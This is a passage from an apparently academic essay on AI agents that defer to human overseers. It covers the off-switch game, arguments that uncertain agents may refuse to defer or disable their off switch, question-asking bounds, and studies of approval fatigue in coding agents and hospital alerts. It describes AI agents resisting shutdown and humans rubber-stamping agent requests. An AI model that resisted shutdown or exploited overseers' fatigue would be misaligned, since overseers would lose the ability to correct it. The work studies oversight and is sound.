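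The robot in this game has to ask because it maximises expected utility, asking carries no penalty, and the human makes no mistakes. If the penalty for asking is more than 8 points, the assistant should book without asking, as it would under the value trigger.

Human error has the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a human who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

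$$\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead, $\pi'$ is how steeply it rises with $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on what the action is worth to her. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. A robot that is fairly sure of its plan should therefore not wait for a very unreliable human. An example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

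The advantage can disappear quickly under a simpler kind of noise, in which Alice gives the wrong answer with some fixed probability, whatever the stakes. The table compares Russell's example with one in which the hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her and the assistant is 90% sure she would like it.

| Alice's error rate | Value of asking, hotel worth −40 to 60 | Value of asking, hotel worth −10 to 90 |
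|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 17.7 | 40.1 |
| 2% | 17.5 | 39.7 |
| 10% | 15.4 | 36.4 |
| 30% | 10.2 | 28.2 |
| Booking without asking | 10 | 40 |

In the first example, asking is better as long as Alice is wrong less than about 31% of the time. In the second, she must be wrong less than about 1.2% of the time. If she approves every request without looking, asking is worth exactly as much as booking, so any drawback to asking, however small, makes it worse than booking (own calculation). Whether such an agent would ask real overseers therefore depends heavily on how often they make mistakes.

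Designers might try to fix this by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulation where the robot gets a noisy estimate of each customer's preferences. More uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait, but the value it produced was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty made the robot worse at picking which action to propose, so the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Permissive agents could have the same problem, because they also choose from many actions.

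### Neth's two reasons

The off-switch game raised hopes that uncertainty about human preferences would be enough to make an agent defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why it might not be.

A permissive agent may not value learning. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes's rule. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can prefer to avoid information, and so can some agents with imprecise probabilities. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt about how it will respond to what it learns. Neth argues that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. Bradley and Steele's result weakens the worry about imprecise probabilities for an agent that uses maximality, because that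 agent may avoid free evidence but never has to.

The other reason is that the agent may expect misleading answers. Alice might be lying or deceiving herself, or the assistant might mishear her. The 1.2% threshold comes from Neth's example, and a more confident assistant would have a lower threshold.

An agent can value learning and still refuse to defer, because deferring means doing what the human says. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would lose nothing by listening to Alice and then deciding for itself, but it would book the hotel whatever she said.

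Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this use of advice in a game of tag, with an adviser that suggested a move at every step. An agent with no advice scored −10.7 on average. With a poor adviser, an agent that took every suggestion at face value scored −13.7, while one that estimated the adviser's reliability scored −8.0. With a good adviser, the same two agents scored −3.3 and −2.8 respectively. Treating advice as evidence was better each time, but in this game the agent knew what the goal was. If an agent's reward function may be wrong, its readiness to discount advice also makes it hard to correct.

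One objection to Neth is that an agent should not defer to someone who is probably mistaken. Neth accepts that refusing to defer is reasonable if the agent's prior beliefs about human preferences are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't need to specify the right reward function in advance. If a human's answers can mislead the agent, designers need to specify the right prior instead, which is presumably just as hard. This seems to me the stronger of his two arguments, since it applies even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

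Besides error, incomplete information can cause difficulty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can have reason to disable its off switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a related problem, in which the human knows her own preferences but only the AI knows how good its proposals are.

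Designers can also train an agent to ask by choosing its rewards. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust it or check. Asking, checking and unsafe outcomes all carry penalties, and the human can step in only if the agent asks. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask near the lava and act alone elsewhere. It never entered the lava, even though the simulated human simply chose at random among safe moves. The training also reduced safety violations in a test with realistic software tools, though a second language model played the human. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on the rewards, if the agent gains by acting alone more often, the human is no worse off. They present these conditions as specifications for the designer to meet, so whether the agent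 asks depends on the designer having set the penalties correctly.

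## Whether the answers shrink the set

An agent that asks whenever its reward hypotheses disagree may at first ask about nearly every decision. If each answer rules out some hypotheses, the questions become less frequent, so the burden on the overseer is temporary. How long it lasts depends on how many hypotheses each answer removes and how fast the agent adds new ones.

### Questions against mistakes

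Suppose the agent starts with $m$ hypotheses, one of which is true, and always chooses between two actions. Under each hypothesis, one of the two is better, and the overseer always answers correctly. If the same action is better under all the remaining hypotheses, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the overseer which action is better and discards every hypothesis that favors the other one. Each answer removes at least one hypothesis, so the agent asks at most $m-1$ questions.

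*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies learners of this kind, which must never be wrong but may say "I don't know" a limited number of times. In one example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a second patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With 30 patrons, there are 870 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 869 answers. Learning the outcome for each group of patrons separately could take over a billion.

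An agent that follows the majority of its $m$ hypotheses makes at most $\log_2 m$ mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. An agent that can choose its questions needs only about $\log_2 m$ questions if it can find ones that split the hypotheses evenly. For 1,000 hypotheses, the limits are 9 mistakes for the first agent, 10 questions for the second, and 999 questions for a cautious agent that asks whenever its hypotheses disagree.

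The limit of 999 is the worst case, in which every question separates one hypothesis from all the others. Suppose a user needs exactly one of 1,000 folders and the agent considers deleting them one by one. A cautious agent may ask about 999 of them before it knows which one she needs. An agent that follows the majority never asks, and its one mistake is deleting the folder she needs. Choosing the order of the questions doesn't help unless the agent can ask about many folders at once, such as whether the one she needs is among a particular 500.

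This is essentially an example from *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010), which works out how many questions a learner saves if it may make a few mistakes. With one mistake allowed, the agent asks when at least $\sqrt m$ hypotheses disagree with the majority, and otherwise follows the majority. Each question removes at least $\sqrt m$ hypotheses. If the agent follows the majority and the majority is wrong, fewer than $\sqrt m$ hypotheses remain, and from then on the agent can ask whenever they disagree. This takes at most $2\sqrt m$ questions, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces that to about $\sqrt{2m}$. With $k$ mistakes allowed, the agent needs at most $(k+1)\,m^{1/(k+1)}$ questions.

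| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed for 1,000 hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 9 | 0 |

Allowing the agent one mistake reduces the worst-case number of questions by about 950. In the earlier example of freeing disk space, the agent loses 1 point for each question and 95 for wrongly deleting a folder. The worst-case total loss is 999 points for an agent that requires unanimity, about 140 for one that may make one mistake, and 855 for one that follows the majority (own calculation). Requiring unanimity gives the best worst-case total only if a mistake is at least 950 times as bad as a question, which may be true of a mistake nobody can undo.

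Another advantage of insisting on unanimity is that the agent needs no feedback except the answers to its questions. In Sayedi and colleagues' model, the learner finds out the right answer after every decision, even when it didn't ask. But an agent that deletes a folder without asking may hear nothing for months and keep deleting similar ones in the meantime, so the limit of nine mistakes no longer holds.

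### When one answer removes many hypotheses

If hypotheses disagree at random instead of one at a time, the agent asks far fewer than $m-1$ questions. Suppose its main hypothesis is true and it keeps 200 others that each disagree with the main one on a random 2% of decisions. The ask rate starts at 98%. Each false hypothesis is eliminated the first time it disagrees, which takes 50 decisions on average. The ask rate falls below 5% after about 215 decisions, and the agent asks about 98 questions in total. With 2,000 false hypotheses, the total is only about 212 (own calculation).

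Hypotheses that rarely disagree take longer to eliminate. If each of the 200 disagrees on one decision in 10,000, the agent asks about only 2% of decisions at the start, but it eventually asks almost 200 questions, spread over tens of thousands of decisions. A hypothesis that matters only in rare emergencies may therefore stay in the set for years.

Shared structure can help even more. If the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, there are infinitely many possible weights, but Li and colleagues show that $d$ exact answers are enough. In their example, an agent crosses a network in which the cost of each link depends on three features. An agent that fits plausible weights to the costs it has seen may never stop taking a path that costs 13, because it estimates that a path costing 12 would cost 14. A more careful agent checks whether it can work out a link's cost by combining costs it already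 knows. This check will fail for at most three of the links it meets.

### Yes-or-no questions chosen by regret

People find it hard to give exact numbers for rewards, so Regan and Boutilier (2009) used yes-or-no questions in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. The reward for each action in each state is known only to lie within some interval, and a person says whether a particular reward is at least $b$, the midpoint of its interval. Either answer halves the interval. A person who dislikes numbers could answer by choosing between a certain outcome and a gamble.

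To choose which reward to ask about, the agent finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. It also finds the reward function under which that policy falls furthest short, and the best policy under that function. It then looks for a reward that has a wide interval and that one of these two policies collects often. A reward that neither policy collects can't change the regret, so the agent doesn't ask about it.

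Regan and Boutilier tested this on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 questions brought the worst-case regret to zero, meaning the agent's policy was best under every reward function still possible. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions, though the agent couldn't yet prove that. A larger problem, about sharing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

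In the random problems, the intervals still had 68% of their original total width when the agent finished. A simpler rule that always halved the widest interval cut this to 16% but reduced regret more slowly. The agent can therefore stop asking long before it knows the reward function, as long as the remaining hypotheses imply the same actions.

These results come from favourable conditions. The answers were simulated and always correct, and the agent could ask about any state before it had to act. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

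### Guarantees for agents that ask as they go

An agent already at work usually has to ask about the decision in front of it, and it may not be able to undo a mistake. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study an agent that tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Its hypotheses are about the demonstrator's actions rather than rewards, and each gives every action a probability. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, if one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30% and another gives them 40% and 60%, the agent takes the first with probability 40% and the second with probability 30%, and asks 30% of the time.

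A parameter $\alpha$ determines how many hypotheses count as leading. The agent keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the likelier ones, so a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more. If $w$ is the probability that the agent gave the true hypothesis at the start, the chance that it ever drops that hypothesis is at most $\alpha/w$. Cohen and colleagues also prove that if $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $|A|$ actions, then

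$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Bigr]\le |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The probability of asking must therefore shrink towards zero, though the agent may never stop asking. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller reduces the limit on the risk of losing the truth tenfold, but raises the limit on questions a thousandfold.

In a toy example, the agent takes over from a travel agent who picks types of restaurant for three fussy clients. It starts with about half a million hypotheses. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. Most steps involve no request, so it asked about roughly 4% of the requests. If all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the theorem's limit for this example is about $10^{50}$ (own calculation), which is too high to show how soon the questions stop. The experiment is better evidence, but it is an easy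 case because the agent learns about four separate preferences from each answer.

Cohen and colleagues point out that their agent does worst when many hypotheses almost agree with the truth and drop out one by one. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single answer nearly doubles the probability of the true hypothesis. Similarly, narrowing $m$ hypotheses to one takes $m-1$ questions if each answer removes one hypothesis, but $\log_2 m$ if each answer removes half.

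Another approach is to ask whenever a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at each of $T$ steps. The payoff $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the chance that action $a$ causes no catastrophe in situation $x$ at step $t$, and the agent never sees it. They assume that what the mentor does in one situation, $\pi(x')$, is nearly as safe as what she does in a similar one, $\pi(x)$:

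$$|\mu_t(x,\pi(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

This isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, there are cases in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. To construct one, they divide the possible situations into many small sections and choose the right action in each independently, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out the right action in another. The agent never asks about most sections, so it has to guess in them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent eventually makes enough of them that a catastrophe is almost certain.

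The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the usual sense. The agent then follows a standard learning method, occasionally asks at random, and asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor has taken the proposed action. As $T$ grows, its ask rate approaches zero, and so does its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

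A successor extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider an agent that may never see the same state twice and can't start again after a mistake. If one action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent low reward, no agent can tell which is which without help. They prove that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor, on average per step, while asking less and less often. If $n$ numbers describe each state, the number of questions grows at most like

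$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

An agent that asks "less and less often" can still ask very often. If we ignore the constants, the ask rate over a million steps is about 3% for states described by one number and 53% for states described by ten. With ten numbers, the rate would take $10^{44}$ steps to reach 1% (own calculation). These are upper limits, so a real agent might ask much less often, but they don't justify promising overseers that the burden will be short.

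Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on similarity between states. The agent knows neither the reward function nor how the world works, but it can let an adviser act for it at any step. If its hypotheses include the true one and the adviser is close enough to rational, the agent gets nearly all the achievable value as its planning horizon grows. Acting alone risks a mistake, and so does delegating to an imperfect adviser. According to a comment under the post, when these risks are balanced, the agent delegates on at most about $t^{2/3}$ steps for a horizon of $t$. If we again ignore constants, that is about 1% of a million steps.

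The guarantee also requires the adviser to be more rational the longer the horizon is, and to know how the world works or at least have well-founded beliefs about it. It allows the adviser to become corrupt, for example because the agent manipulates her, but only if beforehand she avoids corruption as if it led to the worst possible outcome. Kosoy calls the assumptions about the adviser unrealistically strong.

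### What keeps the questions coming, or stops them too early

If the true hypothesis is missing from the agent's list, the agent may stop asking questions without having learned what people want. Suppose all of a delivery robot's hypotheses weigh only time, energy and damage, and all favour a noisy route past a hospital at night. The robot takes that route without asking, and its overseer sees the same drop in questions as if the robot had learned what people want. The robot can find out that its list is incomplete if the answers it gets contradict every hypothesis, but it first has to ask about a situation like this one.

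In 2008, Li and colleagues left open the problem of what to do when the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Cohen and colleagues assume it is on the list, but admit that in many realistic settings it won't be. Plaut and colleagues don't need a list of reward functions, but they still need the mentor's policy to belong to a class the agent knows.

A wrong answer can make the agent discard the true hypothesis. If each answer has a 2% chance of being wrong and the agent discards every hypothesis that an answer contradicts, the true one survives ten questions with probability 82%, but 98 questions with probability only 14% (own calculation). A cautious agent asks more questions, so it is more likely to make this error. It could lower the probability of a contradicted hypothesis instead of discarding it, but then it needs more answers. Li and colleagues calculate how many more for the simplest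 case, in which the agent has to learn a single probability. If the agent could be told the exact probability, one answer would be enough. If each answer is only a yes or no, with yes occurring at the probability the agent is trying to learn, 185 answers are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, study agents that learn from several unreliable teachers. A teacher with reliability $\beta$ who compares two items picks the better one with probability

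$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between them. When the items are nearly equal, $p$ is close to one half. At $p=0.9$, the majority of three independent answers is right about 97% of the time. If $\beta\Delta$ is 0.1, $p$ is only about 0.525, and it takes about 1,080 answers for the majority to be right 95% of the time (own calculation). Comparisons that close seldom have much at stake, so an agent would usually do better to stop asking about them.

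Freedman and colleagues bound the number of questions by $r(1-p)/(p\kappa)$, where $r$ is the number of correct answers needed and $p$ is the worst-case accuracy. They describe $\kappa$ as the confidence level, but the formula makes sense only if $\kappa$ is the permitted chance of failure. The formula also seems to count only wrong answers, since it gives zero for a perfect teacher. With $r=100$ and $\kappa=0.05$, the bound is 222 wrong answers at 90% accuracy and 1,333 at 60%.

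They also tested an agent that plans when to ask and which teacher to ask, using simulated problems of recommending research papers. It earned more than agents that gather answers for a fixed period and then stop. It asked less than those agents at the start, but kept asking occasionally throughout the 1,000 steps. So when teachers are noisy, it may be best to keep asking at a low rate.

More answers correct only independent errors. If an overseer is consistently mistaken about something, each answer will make the agent more confident in the wrong hypothesis. Freedman and colleagues report that in three well-known projects that trained models on human preferences, annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. If all of this disagreement came from independent errors in choosing between two options, each person was wrong 13% to 25% of the time (own calculation). If people wanted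 different things, the agent can't resolve the disagreement by averaging their answers.

Some hypotheses recommend different actions, but the overseer's answers can't tell them apart. The counting argument assumes that she knows which action is right, but she may have no idea whether bed nets or a child's wish would do more good in the long run. An agent that insists on unanimity would ask her every time that choice came up, and her reply, "I don't know", would rule out no hypotheses. In a starker case from Kosoy, an action springs a trap in one possible world and is necessary for success in another, and the two worlds look the same until somebody takes it. No agent can guarantee a good result in both. An agent also can't tell a reward function from its opposite by behaviour alone, unless it assumes something about how people pursue their goals.

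New situations can bring new hypotheses. If the agent adds a whole group of them, Li and colleagues' argument shows that it may need all the questions required to learn within that group, plus one to decide between the group and the rest. (The formula printed in their paper subtracts the questions for deciding between groups, but the argument adds them.)

A simple model shows how this affects the ask rate. Suppose false hypotheses arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per decision. Each disagrees with the truth on some small share of decisions, independently of the others, and every answer is correct. In the long run, the number of hypotheses that disagree on a given decision follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda$, so the ask rate settles at

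$$1-e^{-\lambda}.$$

If a new hypothesis arrives every 20 decisions, the agent keeps asking about 5% of the time in the long run, and if one arrives every two decisions, it asks 39% of the time (own calculation). This long-run rate doesn't depend on how often each hypothesis disagrees, because those that seldom disagree survive longer and accumulate. The rate falls to zero only if new hypotheses stop arriving. That may happen for a robot that always works in the same building, but it is less likely for an agent that takes on a new kind of task every week.

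## What a flood of questions does to overseers

If new reward hypotheses keep arriving, an agent that asks whenever they disagree will never stop asking, and its overseer will have to keep answering. Most guarantees for agents that learn from answers assume an overseer who reads every question and has time for all of them. Whether real overseers read every question depends on how many they receive and how often a question turns out to matter.

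### Capacity

Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes on average to answer a question, and so can handle 30 an hour. Questions arrive at random, $\lambda$ an hour on average, and the time each one takes also varies at random. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from question to answer is $1/(30-\lambda)$ hours.

| Questions per hour | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes |
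| 27 | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 1 hour |
| 30 or more | grows without limit |

In the long run, going from 27 to 29 questions an hour adds only 7% to the reviewer's average workload but triples the average wait. At 29 an hour, a queue that starts empty takes on the order of a hundred hours to settle at its long-run average.

Agents also keep working when reviewers are off duty. If a group of agents asks 8 questions an hour, day and night, a reviewer with an eight-hour day finds 128 waiting each morning and needs almost six hours to clear the backlog. On average, a question then waits about seven hours for an answer (own calculation).

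If each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't grow forever, but the agents lose working time. With 60 such agents, each asking once per hour of work, one reviewer can keep only about 30 of them busy at any time while the rest wait.

If a company runs 30,000 agents at once, one question per agent per hour would occupy 1,000 reviewers. With a single shared queue and about 30 extra reviewers, a question would wait roughly a second before someone picked it up. Sharing the queue doesn't reduce the labour, though, and the person who picks up the question may know nothing about the project. If each agent makes 20 decisions an hour, one question an hour is an ask rate of only 5%. The 18% rate found earlier for ten independent hypotheses would require about 3,700 reviewers, and the 98% rate for 200 hypotheses would require nearly 20,000 (own calculation).

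The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

A larger permissible set also makes each question longer. With ten independent hypotheses and 100 actions, maximality leaves about 94 options. At five seconds per option, the reviewer needs nearly eight minutes to read them and can answer fewer than eight questions an hour. The list rule leaves about ten options, which take about 50 seconds to read. Today's coding agents avoid such lists by proposing one action and asking for permission, and most of the evidence on overseers comes from these requests.

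### When reading a request pays

Reading a request carefully has a cost $k$, say a minute of the overseer's time. If the request is bad with probability $p$, and refusing a bad one averts a loss $L$, reading pays when

$$pL>k.$$

This assumes that reading always reveals a bad request and skimming never does. If reading only raises the chance of catching one from $s$ to $c$, the condition becomes $p\,(c-s)L>k$, and fewer requests are worth reading.

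More hypotheses lower $p$. Suppose the agent always proposes the action that its main hypothesis ranks first. That hypothesis is 90% likely to be true, and the other 10% is spread evenly over the rest, each of which disagrees with it on 2% of decisions, independently of the others. The proposed action is then wrong on 0.2% of decisions (10% of 2%), however many other hypotheses there are. The agent asks about all of those decisions, but as it adds hypotheses, it also asks about more decisions where its proposal was right.

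| Other hypotheses | Ask rate | Chance that a request is bad | Smallest loss that justifies a minute's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1.1% | 1.5 hours of work |
| 50 | 64% | 0.31% | 5.3 hours |
| 200 | 98% | 0.20% | 8.2 hours |

With 200 hypotheses, an overseer can sensibly skim any request that puts less than a day's work at risk (own calculation). Each of the extra hypotheses is so unlikely that a request it prompts is hardly worth her attention, even though they were supposed to make the agent more careful.

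An overseer should still read a question when the loss could be very large. A 0.2% chance of losing 160 hours' work justifies about 20 minutes of reading. People seem to ration their attention this way. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. Some checked less after a run of good results. In a survey by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of software practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

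Rationing works only if the request shows what is at stake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 reports the paper analyses, user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell them what they needed to know. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

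The condition also depends on what the overseer herself gains and loses. If the loss falls on her employer or on strangers, she may skim requests that somebody else would want her to read.

### Approvals in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and said that clicking to approve them leads to "approval fatigue".

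The same users approve plans much less readily, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code submits for approval. This may be partly because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to revise it, whereas a command is usually either fine or not. A plan is also closer to the kind of question a permissive agent needs answered, because it concerns what the user wants done. The contrast suggests that people engage with questions they have an opinion on, though it doesn't show how carefully they read the plans they accept.

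Many users have turned off some or all of the questions. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

If nearly all requests are harmless, an attentive user approves nearly all of them, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself prove that anyone is careless. To find out how attentive people are, someone has to show them a request they should refuse.

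Anthropic studied this with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. Testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

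An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5% (own calculation), which is even lower than their usual rate.

The company ran this study itself and published it to support making the automated check the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the command ran, so people guarding their own files might do better. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being watched, and the planted command was easy to recognise as dangerous. A question prompted by uncertainty about what the user values might concern something she knows well, such as whether she still needs a folder, but the wrong answer wouldn't stand out on the screen.

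The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but it could also reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt. Those who click through quickly see more prompts, so they may be overrepresented at that point.

If fatigue is the cause, asking fewer questions could catch more bad actions. A user who catches 17% of bad actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% in later ones would catch 8% overall across 200 prompts. If the agent showed her only the riskiest 50, she would catch more than that as long as those 50 contained more than about 47% of the bad actions (own calculation). Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, finds the same pattern in a simulation of reviewers who tire. More dangerous actions slip through when the system escalates everything than when it escalates about two thirds.

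### Evidence from outside the company

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

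That is more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, and the attention condition suggests why. Seven of the 18 requests were bad, so reading them was worthwhile. The descriptions covered everyday matters in plain language, and the whole job took under two and a half minutes. The two studies also count different things as failures. Thirty of the 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which some may have welcomed, while only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

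Showing people fewer prompts didn't help them block bad actions in Yan's study. For a second group, an automated review allowed 8 harmless actions and sent the other 10 to the group, including all 7 bad ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than the people who saw all 18 requests. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. For each they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and in 114 of 140 cases they chose "ask". Choosing "ask" only postponed the decision, and it is close to what a designer does by making an agent ask whenever its hypotheses disagree. When the requests came, these participants approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every request individually.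 The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the "never" rules had already removed some requests and Yan recruited extra people for this group alone. Perhaps writing the rules made participants feel protected.

Developers' survey answers are consistent with selective attention. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, they probably overstate how careful people are.

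Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share was only slightly lower, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were more careful about four of the seven action types, possibly because the changes gave them something concrete to check.

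Reading closely doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In a laboratory study with 36 Python programmers, Dissanayake and colleagues had a coding agent write functions that sometimes contained a defect the visible tests didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

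A visible failure may make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. When the hidden defect came right after a task whose tests had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after adjusting for difficulty.

### Alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have had a version of this problem for much longer. Prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and doses, and they can override the warnings. Overriding a warning is like approving an agent's request, because in both cases a person lets an action proceed after a prompt to reconsider.

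*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Experts who checked the overrides against guidelines and patient records judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly justified, often because the patient had taken the drug before without harm. Overrides of warnings about kidney function were justified far less often in some hospitals. A high override rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the alerts are poor or clinicians are ignoring good ones.

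The two causes are linked. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians miss the ones that matter. False alarms dilute $p$ here too, but the habit persists even when there is a good reason to read an alert.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate two explanations for alert fatigue, using records of 112 primary care clinicians and more than a million reminders. The first was overload, in which clinicians receive too many alerts at once and too few are informative, and the second was desensitisation, in which they gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any reminder.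 Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw had no effect, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months.

These are correlations across clinicians, and an earlier study cited in the paper did find a decline over time, from about 50% to 35% in 36 weeks. Still, the correlations suggest that repetition and crowding do more damage than total workload. A permissive agent is prone to both, and it repeats any question the overseer can't settle.

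Whether people attend to an alert also depends on when it arrives. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* opens a patient's chart with a specific goal and dismisses an alert about something else because it isn't a priority then. Similarly, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people who use agents have to pursue their own goal and supervise the system at the same time.

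Some kinds of alert are more effective than others. In a hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 0.99%. The hospital had assigned different kinds of problem to each level, so the level alone can't explain all of the difference.

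### What an approval is worth

Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are bad and the overseer refuses 3% of the good ones. If she catches a share $c$ of the bad ones, the chance that an approved action is bad is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-c)}{0.01\,(1-c)+0.99\times0.97}.$$

The table applies this to the catch rates from the two experiments (own calculation).

| Catch rate | Measured for | Share of requests approved | Bad actions among those approved |
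|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | testers after 50 or more prompts | 97.0% | 0.98% |
| 13.6% | all testers | 96.9% | 0.89% |
| 59.6% | Yan's participants, approving each action | 96.4% | 0.42% |
| 89% | the automated check | 96.1% | 0.11% |

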